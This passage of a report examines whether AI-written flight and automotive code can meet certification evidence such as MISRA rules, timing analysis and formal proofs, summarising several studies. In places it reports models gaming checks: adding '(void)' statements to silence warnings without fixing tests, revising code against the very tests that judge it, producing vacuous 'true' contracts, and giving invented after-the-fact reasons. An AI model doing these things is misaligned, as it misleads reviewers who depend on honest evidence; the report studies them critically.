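| 7 | 430 | 434 | 432 | None | R1 |
| 8 | NaN, marked valid | Invalid | 432 | Fault | R0, R3 |
| 9 | NaN, marked valid | 250 | 250 | None | R0, R2 |
| 10, after a restart | Invalid | Invalid | 0 | Fault, no data | R4 |

Test 9 shows a side effect of R0. In this situation, the original function held the last output and set the fault flag, while the repaired one carries on with the good sensor and clears the flag. That is probably better, but the safety assessors should know about the change when they consider R0.

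The compiler can also undo part of the repair. The widely used C compiler GCC has an option that lets it assume no value is ever NaN or infinite, and its faster-arithmetic setting, `-ffast-math`, includes that option. *Problems with -ffast-math and isnan*, a 2006 GCC bug report, discusses how this assumption stops NaN checks from working. Under the same assumption, `isfinite()` could always return true, even though a reviewer can still see the check in the source.

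The option is off by default, but an agent with access to the build settings might switch it on to speed up a slow program. DO-178C expects the developer's plans to specify such options and their effects. The team should also run test 8 on a program built with the same options as the flight version.

### Evidence still missing

The repaired function is better code, but it isn't ready for approval. By hand count, the ten tests give it full MC/DC, and these items are still missing:

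- a review of the requirements and the code by someone other than their developer
- low-level tests that someone other than the programmer has derived
- a coverage measurement from a qualified tool, and a check of any instructions that the compiler added
- a MISRA report on the final version
- evidence that the tests exercised the function's links with the rest of the software, including every place that calls it
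- tests on the aircraft's own computer
- limits on how much stack memory and time the function can use.

According to AdaCore, most of the tests can earn certification credit on an emulator, which imitates the aircraft's processor on an ordinary computer. The tests that show that the software and hardware work together still need the aircraft's actual computer, because some errors appear only there.

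Showing that the function meets its time limit requires a different kind of evidence from the tests so far. Worst-case execution time is the longest a piece of code can take on the processor that will run it. Flight software typically repeats its work in a fixed cycle. If the cycle is 20 milliseconds, all the functions in it must finish within that time in every cycle, because a correct airspeed that arrives too late can be as harmful as a wrong one.

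Timing the function during tests gives the longest observed time, which may be far below the worst case. Much of the difference comes from the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. As an invented example, suppose the function reads or writes memory 20 times, and each access takes 2 processor cycles if the data is in the cache and 60 if it isn't. A test that calls the function repeatedly keeps all the data in the cache and measures 40 cycles for memory access. In flight, other functions may replace the contents of the cache between calls, and the same accesses then take 1,200 cycles.

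A static timing tool calculates an upper bound instead. It divides the program into blocks without branches, works out the longest time each could take on the given processor, and finds the path with the largest total. It also needs a limit on how many times each loop can repeat. AbsInt, which sells such a tool, notes that the analysis has to use the object code because the compiler, the linker and the hardware all affect the time. The repaired function should be fairly easy to analyse, since it has no loops and few paths. The original called `calloc`, which may have to search for a free block of memory, and the length of that search can depend on all the program's earlier requests.

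Stack memory, which holds a function's temporary data while it runs, has the same problem. AdaCore warns that measuring stack use during tests can create false confidence, because there is no proof that the tests included the worst case.

A coding agent could run these tools if the team gave it access to them and to the target computer. But it can't derive the results from the C code, and the function's time limit has to come from the design of the whole system.

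### People write such code too

Human programmers also make every fault found in the original function. AdaCore says that the first run of a rule checker on existing code commonly finds hundreds or thousands of deviations. The unreachable code in Chen's test program didn't come from a coding agent. Conventional code generators can cause similar problems. Mobility Engineering Technology notes that they may insert code that can be explained only by how the model works, not by any requirement.

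DO-178C's objectives are the same whoever wrote the code, so an assessor has no reason to reject a function just because a model produced it, though reviewing it can involve different work. Comparing an agent's first draft with a programmer's reviewed and corrected one would be unfair.

One difference is volume, which gives reviewers more to decide as well as more to read. If an agent adds one unrequested behaviour every 200 lines, a day's output of 10,000 lines requires 50 decisions. Removing a limit takes a minute, but deciding what an aircraft should do without airspeed data may take several meetings. A human programmer who adds unrequested behaviours at the same rate per line writes far fewer lines, so there is time to make each decision.

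An agent's additions also tend to look reasonable, so they may attract less attention than odd or clumsy code. Language models learn from existing code, in which null checks, limits and histories are common and often useful. A reviewer who sees `if (out > 400.0f)` may assume that it comes from a requirement in another document.

The reviewer can also ask a programmer why the limit is 400. The programmer might answer that an older sensor was unreliable above that speed, which would reveal that the limit is out of date. A coding agent will also answer, but it may give a plausible reason generated afterwards that has nothing to do with where the number came from. The session record is more useful, especially if it shows that the agent copied the limit from another file. The difference between programmers and agents is easy to exaggerate, since programmers forget their reasons and much of the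 code in service has no author left to ask.

The agent can avoid some of the five problems if it gets the objectives in advance. Heap allocation is the easiest to avoid, because the rule fits in one sentence and a checker can enforce it during the run. The speed limit and the null-pointer check should mostly disappear if the agent has to name a requirement for every statement and can't add tests to close coverage gaps. None of this is guaranteed, so researchers measure how often generated code breaks such rules.

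The NaN problem is only partly avoidable. An agent that knows Directive 4.15 can add `isfinite()`, but it still has to choose what happens when the check fails, and the safety assessors need to approve that choice. No coding rule determines what the software must output at power-up, before it has a valid reading, so the agent should stop and ask.

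## How has AI-written code measured up to safety coding rules?

Researchers have measured violations of coding rules more than any other part of the certification evidence, because a checker can count them in seconds. Most studies use a version of the MISRA rules. MISRA C has three grades: mandatory rules allow no exceptions, required rules allow exceptions with a written justification, and advisory rules are recommendations. A total that combines all three can be misleading.

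### Asking for compliant code

*An Empirical Study of the Code Generation of Safety-Critical Software Using LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), one of the first studies, had a GPT-based model write a shutdown algorithm for a nuclear plant and a cruise control for a car. From a general description, the model wrote 63 lines that covered about 30% of the functions needed. Itemised requirements raised coverage to 80%, but the shutdown code still lacked hysteresis, a gap between the switch-on and switch-off thresholds that stops a noisy reading from flipping the output back and forth.

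A third prompt added details of the field and a list of coding rules. The researchers rated the resulting 144 lines of code complete, correct and compliant with MISRA C:2004. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, still gave five style warnings. Much of the improvement came from the knowledge engineers put into the prompt.

The results were worse when the prompt only told the chatbot to comply with the rules. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five free chatbots for C++ code that implemented popular checksum algorithms and was "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. A checksum is a number calculated from a message so that the receiver can detect corrupted data. Umer checked the code against the 2008 edition of the rules with PC-lint Plus, a commercial analyser.

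| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Different rules broken | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3) | 60 | 13 | 4 | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | 8 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | 9 | Yes |
| Gemini (2.0 Flash) | 65 | 32 | 9 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | 14 | Yes |

None of the programs complied, and the one with the fewest violations didn't compile. But the totals make some of the differences between programs look larger than they are. Sixteen of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from two lines of test code. One of these lines listed eight test values, and the checker counted all eight as violations of one rule and four of them again as violations of another.

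That left two violations in ChatGPT's checksum code, one of them advisory. The other was in the expression `(sum2 << 8U) | sum1`. C++ widens a 16-bit number before shifting it, and the rule requires the programmer to convert the result back immediately so that no extra bits get into the rest of the calculation. In this function `sum2` never exceeds 254, so the shifted value is at most 65,024 and fits in 16 bits. The violation is therefore harmless unless somebody changes the line that limits `sum2`. The code from Gemini and Meta AI, by contrast, mixed signed and unsigned numbers in the checksum calculations themselves.

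A later study used newer models and left the test code out of the count. In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, a report from Middle East Technical University in Turkey, Öztop (2026) tested six assistants in December 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a model the report calls Claude 5.5 Sonnet, probably a slip for Sonnet 4.5. Each assistant did two tasks in C three times, each time in a new session, which produced 36 files. The prompts gave exact parameters and demanded full MISRA C compliance, and PC-lint Plus checked the code against MISRA C:2012.

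The first task was CRC16, a common checksum. The second was COBS, an encoding that removes every zero byte from a message so that a zero can mark the end of a packet. For example, the bytes 45 00 00 3C become 02 45 01 02 3C, where each inserted number gives the distance to the next zero or to the end. COBS is harder to write safely because it involves pointers and a buffer that could overflow.

| Assistant | CRC16: violations per file | COBS: violations per file | COBS: required rules only | COBS programs that worked first time |
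|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 2 of 3 |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 9.7 | 0.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 15.3 | 2.7 | 2 of 3 |

Some of the files complied with MISRA, although Öztop concludes that all six models failed to. Gemini's three CRC16 files contained one advisory violation in total, so at least two had none, and all three worked first time. By the same reasoning, at least 10 of the 18 CRC16 files broke no required rule. No file in either task broke a mandatory rule. The models of late 2025 could therefore sometimes write small MISRA-compliant functions without seeing a checker's output.

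The COBS violations were also less serious than the totals suggest. About half of the 132 violations broke one advisory rule, which recommends a single exit at the end of each function. The models tended to return early when they detected an error such as a full buffer, which is common practice in ordinary C. Of the 32 violations of required rules, 15 were missing declarations, which a real project would normally keep in a separate header file. A checker can find both kinds every time, and they are easy to correct.

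### Few violations, but does it work?

Claude had the fewest violations on COBS, but two of its three programs failed because they put extra zeros in the output. A receiver would treat a zero in the middle of an encoded packet as the end of the packet. Öztop suggests that the model may have followed the coding rules at the expense of the algorithm. This is possible, but three programs are too few to show it, and the same model had the most violations on CRC16, where all its programs worked.

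ChatGPT was the only assistant whose COBS programs all worked first time. Both ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also wrote a decoder, although the prompt had asked only for an encoder. Öztop points out that this extra code unfairly raised their violation counts, which is a reasonable objection when comparing models. But the decoders also contained the most dangerous violations in the study, three calculations that could produce an invalid memory address. In a certified project, a reviewer would have asked why the program included a decoder.

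Unfinished code can also produce a low issue count. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared human and AI-written changes to open-source projects. A static analyser found 159 issues in GPT-4o's changes, 160% more than in the human ones. Qwen3-Coder's changes had 53, which was 13% fewer than the human ones, but 44 of its changes were empty or contained only partial code. For this reason, Huang and colleagues warn in *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) that such counts make sense only alongside a program's size and completeness.

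Counting only programs that both work and comply with the rules is a better measure than counting violations. *CertiCoder*, by Gou, Yao and colleagues, applied this measure to C programs for problems from a programming contest site. Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 to 14 billion parameters initially scored near zero. Training them on examples of specific MISRA violations raised the score and mostly preserved correctness. These are small models from 2024, so their initial scores are weak evidence about current models.

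### Faults that a rule checker doesn't look for

Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) give the most useful list of faults in *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, though they didn't check the code against MISRA rules. They had six models write four driving functions and tested the code in a traffic simulator that Volvo Cars also uses. The models were an April 2024 version of GPT-4 and five open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Each model wrote every function 20 times, in Python because the code was for early prototypes, not cars on the road.

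| Function | GPT-4: successes out of 20 | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Brake above a set speed | 20 | 17 |
| Change lane to the right if another vehicle is in the same lane | 18 | 2 at most |
| Adapt speed to the vehicle in front | 6 | 3 |
| Change lane to avoid an imminent collision | 1 | 0 |

In the hardest tests, a car cut in 0.4 seconds ahead and braked, sometimes with another vehicle blocking the lane the program would need. The researchers examined the failed programs and listed the causes. The last column of the table below shows where a certification process would most likely catch each one.

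| Fault | Example | Most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A different action from the required one | The car reverses or slows down when the requirement says to brake | Review of the code against the requirement |
| An unsuitable threshold | The lane change starts too late | Requirements review, since the number should be in the requirement |
| A missed special case | The program divides by the relative speed of two cars when it is zero | Robustness tests |
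| A wrong assumption about the data | The program treats the first car in a list as the one in front | Tests with several cars in different positions |
| An action requested twice | The car moves two lanes instead of one and leaves the road | Tests that run over time |
| Misuse of an interface | The program asks for a position under the wrong name, although the prompt gave the right one | Compiler or integration tests |
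| Code that nobody requested | The program contains its own copy of a test case | Tracing the code to requirements |

Most models made the division mistake. C code could contain several of the other faults and still pass every MISRA check, because MISRA's rules don't cover driving logic, such as how to determine which car is in front.

Some of the failures came from the requirements. Nouri and colleagues deliberately gave no thresholds for a safe distance or an imminent collision, to avoid steering the models towards one solution. GPT-4 had to supply its own values, which a certified project would have specified, and the researchers think that adjusting them could have improved its result of 1 in 20. The first requirement, as printed, also gave the speed limit as 10 m/s², which is an acceleration. GPT-4 still passed all 20 runs, presumably by treating the limit as metres per second, but a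 requirements review should catch such a mistake before anyone writes code.

In a companion study, *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, Andersson and colleagues, 2025), a script turned the simulator's results into a short written report, giving details such as the time and speed of a collision, and the model used it to revise its code. With GPT-4, this raised the number of working speed-control programs from 6 to 11 out of 20, and of collision-avoidance programs from 1 to 2. Corrections could also do harm, as six of 20 attempts to correct the collision-avoidance function left a program that wouldn't run or that crashed in some scenarios. The successes are also weaker evidence than they look, because the model had revised its code to pass the same tests used to judge it.

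Nouri and colleagues also showed a recorded demonstration of their tool to 11 specialists at two carmakers, who had 12 years' experience on average. Seven called it very useful and the other four useful. None agreed with the common complaint that AI-written code is needlessly complex, and three who had reviewed such code found it easy to understand. But all 11 agreed that models misinterpret specialist terms, such as those in the car industry's safety standards, and they wanted people to keep reviewing and testing any code meant for production.

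### A comparison with code already on the road

Judging a violation count also requires knowing how many violations professional engineers leave in finished code. The October 2026 study of AUMOVIO's coding assistant, by researchers from Amazon and AUMOVIO, makes this comparison. Zinovyeva and colleagues collected over 6,000 functions from production code and held back 822 for testing, 574 in C and 248 in C++. Each model wrote its own version of these test functions, and the researchers scored the model's version and the human original in the same way.

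The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from April 2025, with detailed prompts alone, after fine-tuning (further training) on AUMOVIO's code, and after fine-tuning on a curated set without near-duplicates. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro with the same kind of prompt. The table shows the average number of violations per function.

| Source of the code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
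|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | **1.22** | **0.54** | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on the curated set | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | **0.02** |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Nova Pro, prompted | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | **0.84** | 0.06 |

On C, every model did better than the engineers whose code was already in production vehicles. Zinovyeva and colleagues reject a face-value reading of this result, which would make it the strongest so far in favour of AI-written safety code, because their checker was a set of text patterns based on AUMOVIO's priorities, such as checking a pointer before using it, rather than a full MISRA checker. A short invented example shows the problem.

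```c
static void set_rpm(Motor *m, uint16_t rpm)
{
    m->rpm = rpm;
}

void start_motor(Motor *m)
{
    if (m != NULL) {
        set_rpm(m, 800U);
    }
}
```

The word `static` means that other files can't call `set_rpm` by name. The only caller of `set_rpm` in this file has already checked the pointer, so a null pointer can't reach it. A checker that analyzes one function at a time still reports a violation, because `set_rpm` has no check of its own. Adding a second check there would remove the violation without making the program safer.

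The generated functions contained many such checks. The engineers often left them out because they knew that a caller or a module-wide rule already guaranteed the condition. The extra checks take up memory and complicate worst-case timing analysis. The unreachable null-pointer check in the airspeed function would have scored well here.

The models had another advantage because their prompts included the full set of scoring rules, with examples of code that follows each rule and code that breaks it. The engineers had written their code earlier, under the company's normal process.

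On C++ coding rules, the engineers did best, with 0.84 violations per function compared with 1.25 for the best model. These rules give more weight to the company's own conventions for interfaces and layers, which are hard to satisfy by adding checks. Fine-tuning on the curated set moved Qwen3-32B's scores towards the engineers' in three of the four columns, improving them on C++ and worsening them on C. One would expect this if the scores mostly measure how closely code resembles a particular style. The differences in C++ architecture scores are too small to mean much.

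Zinovyeva and colleagues didn't compile or test the generated functions, so a function could check every pointer, compute the wrong engine speed and still get a perfect score. But they consider their checker useful as a quick filter before a developer submits code.

The developers in the two-week pilot were less impressed by the code than the scores might suggest. Of the nine, one said it always followed the rules, five said it did most of the time, and one said it never did. They rated the assistant 3.89 out of 5 overall. Four used it daily and four rarely. Six of the eight who stated a preference chose the prompted models over the fine-tuned ones, perhaps because the prompted commercial models answered in 15 to 29 seconds and the fine-tuned ones took about 90. All of this comes from a survey of volunteers, and nobody recorded how much of the generated code they kept.

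### Can an agent get the count to zero?

None of these studies measured how well current agents can revise their code until a MISRA checker finds no violations, but Umer's repair experiments give some idea. Umer gave each chatbot its own code, along with the number and wording of a rule the code broke, and asked it to find and fix all the violations. Across three rules, the chatbots fixed 42 of 79. When Umer pointed to a specific line, they fixed that line every time. A checker also reports the line of each violation, so an agent could probably remove most warnings.

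Some of the repairs removed the warning without fixing the problem behind it. Microsoft Copilot's test program calculated two checksums and never used them, which broke a rule against unused variables. An unused checksum usually means that the test never checks its answer. Copilot added `(void)crc32;` and a matching statement for the other variable, which do nothing except count as uses. Meta AI fixed a similar violation by returning one of its checksums as the program's exit code. Neither repair made the program compare a checksum with a correct value.

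Models may also follow a checker when they shouldn't. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested seven ways of giving models an analyser's security findings. When a task required the behaviour that a rule flagged, the models tended to remove it and break the program, even if the prompt told them to put the specification first. The paper suggests letting a model either fix a finding or justify the code against the specification. Similarly, MISRA lets a team break a required rule if it documents the reason. An agent could draft the justification, but an engineer would have to decide whether to accept it.

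Even an accurate report of zero warnings doesn't prove compliance. According to *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role* (2018), some rules are undecidable, which means no algorithm can always tell whether a program follows them. For such a rule, a checker must sometimes miss violations or give false alarms. Other rules require the checker to analyze more than one source file, and sometimes the whole program. An agent that checks each function right after writing it could get no warnings each time, yet the combined program could still break a rule.

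### Failed tests and missing tests

Nearly all the models in these studies are out of date. Umer's were from 2024 and early 2025, and Nouri and colleagues' best model was from April 2024. The AUMOVIO study appeared in October 2026 but used models from May 2025 or earlier. The newest models with published MISRA results in these studies are the ones Öztop tested in December 2025. None of the studies tested a model from late 2026.

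GPT-6 Astra did well on the hidden tests of Egashira and colleagues, so newer models would probably make fewer mistakes like the extra zeros in COBS. They may also follow MISRA rules more closely on the first attempt, but someone would need to run the checker to find out. Faults caused by gaps in the requirements, such as the missing thresholds, are likely to last longer.

The studies also cover only a small part of what a certification reviewer would ask for.

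| Study | Did the code run and give the right results? | Did it follow coding rules? | Other certification evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes with the most detailed prompt, including on out-of-range inputs | MISRA C:2004, by the researchers' assessment | None |
| Umer | Compiled only | MISRA C++:2008 | None |
| Öztop | One test input per task | MISRA C:2012 | None |
| Nouri and colleagues | Up to seven traffic scenarios | Not checked | None |
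| Zinovyeva and colleagues | Not checked | Text patterns only | The models received the requirements, but nobody checked whether the code met them |

No study here measured structural coverage from requirements-based tests, had an independent reviewer compare the code with its requirements, or calculated worst-case timing on the target processor. *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* went further on correctness, reporting 540, 59 and 46 successes out of 800 for three car modules, but none of these studies checked generated code against a full set of certification objectives.

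Nobody ran a full certification exercise in these studies, so they don't show that AI-written code would fail one, though people who doubt such code sometimes treat the missing exercise as a bad result. The five programs in Umer's study did fail a test, which is evidence about those models with that prompt. A clean MISRA report or a high score on hidden tests is also limited evidence, because it doesn't show that the code would meet the other certification objectives.

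A fair trial wouldn't be very hard to set up. A team could have an agent and experienced engineers implement the same few functions from approved requirements, with the same checkers and review time. Assessors who didn't know who wrote the code would then count the unmet objectives in each first submission and the hours needed to correct them. The engineers' count matters as much as the agent's, since their code wouldn't pass the first time either.

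## Can formal proof supply the missing evidence?

Tests check only a sample of inputs, and a MISRA checker doesn't check whether a program computes the right result. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program satisfies a written specification for every input the specification allows. Engineers have used it for decades, but it took so much expert work that it was practical for few projects. AI models can now do much of that work, so proof may be a way to certify AI-written code.

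### A contract and a prover

A contract is a specification for one function. Its precondition is what the caller must guarantee, and its postcondition is what the function must deliver in return. The example below is a function that limits a value to a range, preceded by its three-line contract in ACSL, a specification language for C.

```c
/*@ requires lo <= hi;
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures lo <= \result <= hi; */
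int limit(int x, int lo, int hi)
{
    if (x < lo) { return lo; }
    if (x > hi) { return hi; }
    return x;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the lower limit must not exceed the upper one. The `assigns` line means the function changes no data elsewhere in the program. The `ensures` line is the postcondition that the result lies between the limits.

A prover turns the code and its contract into logical statements called proof obligations. If `x` is below `lo`, the function returns `lo`, so the prover must show that `lo` lies between `lo` and `hi`. This follows from the precondition. Without the precondition, the proof would fail, because with `lo` at 10, `hi` at 5 and `x` at 0, the function returns 10, which is above the upper limit. The other two paths are just as easy to prove. Three short proofs therefore cover all of the roughly 4 × 10^28 permitted combinations of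 the three 32-bit inputs. The prover also checks that every call to `limit` elsewhere in the program meets the precondition.

For harder obligations, the prover uses a solver, which looks for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If it shows that none exist, the obligation holds. If it runs out of time, the code could still be right or wrong.

This contract has a serious weakness, though, because the following function also satisfies it:

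```c
int limit(int x, int lo, int hi) { return lo; }
```

The proof succeeds because the lower limit is always within the range. If an autopilot used this function to keep a control surface between −10 and +10 degrees, the surface would always go to −10. A single test with `x` at 3 would expose the fault.

A better contract would also require the function to return `x` unchanged when `x` is in range. But that would still let it return `hi` when `x` is below `lo`. A complete postcondition has to cover all three cases:

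```c
ensures \result == (x < lo ? lo : (x > hi ? hi : x));
```

This is practically the program again, written as one expression.

### What the aviation supplement accepts

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants get certification credit for these methods without justifying them as an alternative to the standard, according to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA study. Proof can show that source code is accurate, consistent and compliant with its low-level requirements, and it can replace some tests. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, describes a detailed process for doing this with SPARK, a version of the Ada language with built-in contracts.

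Structural coverage measures which code ran, and a proof doesn't run anything. DO-333 therefore asks for other evidence when proof replaces tests:

- The proof covers each requirement completely, and the team has justified every assumption.
- The set of requirements is complete, so that it defines an output for every input condition.
- No output depends on an input that the requirements don't connect it to.
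- The program contains no extraneous code.

The requirements for the airspeed function would have failed on completeness, because R3 gave no output for a power-up with both sensors invalid.

Combining proof with tests can reduce the work that proof saves. The slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) describe a draft that required conventional structural coverage if any testing was used to show that the executable code complied with its requirements.

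Even with a complete set of proofs, someone has to check that each contract expresses its requirement. The method must also be sound, meaning it never proves a false statement. For example, a prover that treated C integers as unlimited would accept that `x + 1` is always greater than `x`, which fails at the largest integer. A NASA contractor's *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report* examined such soundness problems in three categories of tools and simulated the qualification of two tool sets. A prover generally needs only one of the two lowest tool qualification levels, so qualifying one is far more realistic than qualifying a coding agent.

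A proof about source code also doesn't rule out compiler mistakes, so the team must show that the proved properties still hold in the object code. The team must still test the code on the target computer, because a proof relies on a description of the hardware that may be wrong.

All this is permitted but not routine. Military Embedded Systems calls the lack of general consensus on how to apply DO-333 a major roadblock. An applicant who applied this rarely used supplement to AI-written code would have to explain two unfamiliar things to the authority.

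### Can models write code that a prover accepts?

*Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* (2025) reports the largest experiment on safety-critical C. Ten models wrote three real automotive modules using four kinds of prompt, with or without a worked example and with or without a request for step-by-step reasoning. The prover accepted about two-thirds of the programs for one module but under 8% for each of the other two, a difference that matters more than any ranking of the models.

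The programs also often followed the company's other rules. When they broke one, they typically read or wrote a signal more than once or gave a variable a wider scope than necessary. Reading a signal twice can be dangerous even in a program with a valid proof, if the proof assumes that the value stays the same between the two readings and it changes.

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examines what such proofs leave out, using two modules from Scania trucks. One warns the driver when the power steering fluid is low, and the other blocks the gearbox when a gear change could make the engine overspeed. A program can satisfy its contract and still call a function in another module that it shouldn't, if the call doesn't affect anything the contract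 covers. The researchers therefore wrote a second kind of contract for each module, listing which outside functions it may call and in what order, and built a tool that checks most of these rules.

They ran four checks on Scania's own code and on versions written by two models. All versions compiled, and the table shows the results of the other three checks.

| Module | Written by | Proof | MISRA check | Interface rules |
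|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | Scania's engineers | All 86 obligations | Failed: 6 required-rule violations | Passed |
| Gearbox | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Gearbox | GPT-4o | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Steering fluid | Scania's engineers | All 80 obligations | Failed, but only because of included header files | Passed |
| Steering fluid | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Timed out | Failed | Passed |
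| Steering fluid | GPT-4o | Timed out | Failed | Passed |

Claude's code for the gearbox passed every check. The engineers' code had violations, which Amilon and colleagues attribute to Scania's own adaptations of the MISRA rules. On the steering fluid module, the prover finished checking the engineers' code in 8.4 seconds but timed out on the generated versions after 600 seconds.

A timeout doesn't mean the generated code was wrong. The comparison also favours the engineers, because the researchers had spent time making sure the contracts and the engineers' code fitted together. A correct program with a different structure might need extra annotations before the prover could finish. But an unfinished proof earns no certification credit, and the team would have to test that module or rewrite it.

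Writing the contracts took the most work. Each module took about two person-weeks, and only about one day of that went on the interface rules. The steering fluid module has 88 lines of C and 271 lines of contracts. Its plain-language requirements were so poor that the researchers had to read the existing code to work out what some of them meant. That is reasonable in a study of proof tools, but in a certified project it could turn a fault in the code into part of the specification.

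### Verification results as feedback

In the Scania experiments, the models got no chance to correct their code after a failed proof. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system called FORGE that gives models that chance. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote Java controllers for a ground robot (23 requirements), the safety system of an underwater vehicle (51) and a robot that searches for gas leaks (81).

FORGE uses model-driven engineering tools, which convert code and design models from one form into another by fixed rules. It extracts a formal model from the Java and passes versions of it to three verification tools. Dafny checks a contract for each change of operating mode, FDR4 checks whether the controller can get stuck, and Isabelle proves properties of the whole model. An ordinary program then turns each failure into an instruction for correcting the Java.

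| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Runs | Runs that ended with every check passed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 30 | 0 |
| Compiler and translation errors only | 15 | 0 |
| All feedback, including verification failures | 15 | 15 |

The successful runs took only two or three rounds, so verification feedback helps a model produce code that passes these tools' checks. The zeros are less serious than they look, though. All ten single attempts at the gas robot failed to compile. All ten at the ground robot used a name that clashed with a reserved word, which doesn't affect how the robot behaves. Isabelle rejected another controller because its final mode had nothing left to do, and adding an idle step fixed it.

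More seriously for certification, FORGE generates its Dafny contracts from the Java code, not from the requirements. If the drone's code contained the faulty `metres < 500`, the contract would contain it too, and the proof could still succeed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements check finds missing implementations but not incorrect ones.

They also found that early versions of the system produced contracts consisting only of the word "true", which any program satisfies. They corrected this and added an audit that rejects such empty proofs. They say certification would still need tool qualification, validation of the requirements and independence, among other things. They have not proved that the extracted model means the same as the Java code.

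### Proofs too long to read

The large projects of late 2026 show that models can now write proofs about real software. The 2025 benchmarks that Wei and colleagues cite had made this look far off. On one of them, CLEVER, models solved about 1 of 161 problems. Each problem required a model to write a specification that matched a hidden one, then write a program and prove that it satisfied the specification.

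Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. The proofs started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 such tests, Claude proved that the program would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that these proofs hold within a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

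The proof covers every permitted input, but the property it establishes is narrow. A library that always returned the wrong answer without crashing would satisfy it, and so would airspeed software that never reported more than 400 knots.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of something closer to a program's purpose. Google DeepMind's agents proved key security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's standard implementation, for example that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions.

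Nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines, because a small program called a kernel checks every step. The kernel is part of Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent kernels written in different programming languages, so a team can check the same proof with more than one. The model that found the proof needs no qualification, since a wrong step would fail the check. The Ethereum Foundation points out a remaining risk. Before the kernel runs, another part of Lean translates the theorem into the kernel's language, and a fault there could produce a valid proof of a different statement.

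The same slides describe how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. The theorem they show states that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original. By itself, this theorem has the same kind of weakness as the first contract for `limit`, because a "compressor" and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would satisfy it. The new version also passed zlib's test suite, and gaps like this one are one reason to keep tests alongside proofs.

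Several of these projects worked on compiled code, which would be useful at Level A, where the developer has to account for instructions that the compiler added. An earlier example is seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers at Trustworthy Systems proved the C code correct in 2009 and later extended the proof to the binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler or linker. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about a complete program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, and notes that the source language also doesn't matter when working on binaries.

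None of these projects attempted safety certification. Cryptography also suits proof unusually well because its specifications often exist already, whereas no published standard defines what a particular aircraft should do when its airspeed sensors disagree. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, for example, describes proofs that code correctly implements published standard algorithms, with agents writing some of the proofs.

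### Does it still matter who wrote the code?

One view is that proof makes it irrelevant who wrote the code. A prover uses only the code and the contract, so the result is the same whether the author is an agent, a subcontractor or a senior engineer. Amilon and colleagues base their whole process on this view, treating specifications and tools as trusted and every implementation as untrusted, including those written by people.

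Proof also removes the risk that an agent will revise a wrong program until it happens to pass. If the contract is fixed, a sound prover will never accept a program that violates it, however many versions the agent submits, so there is no need to hide the contract from the agent.

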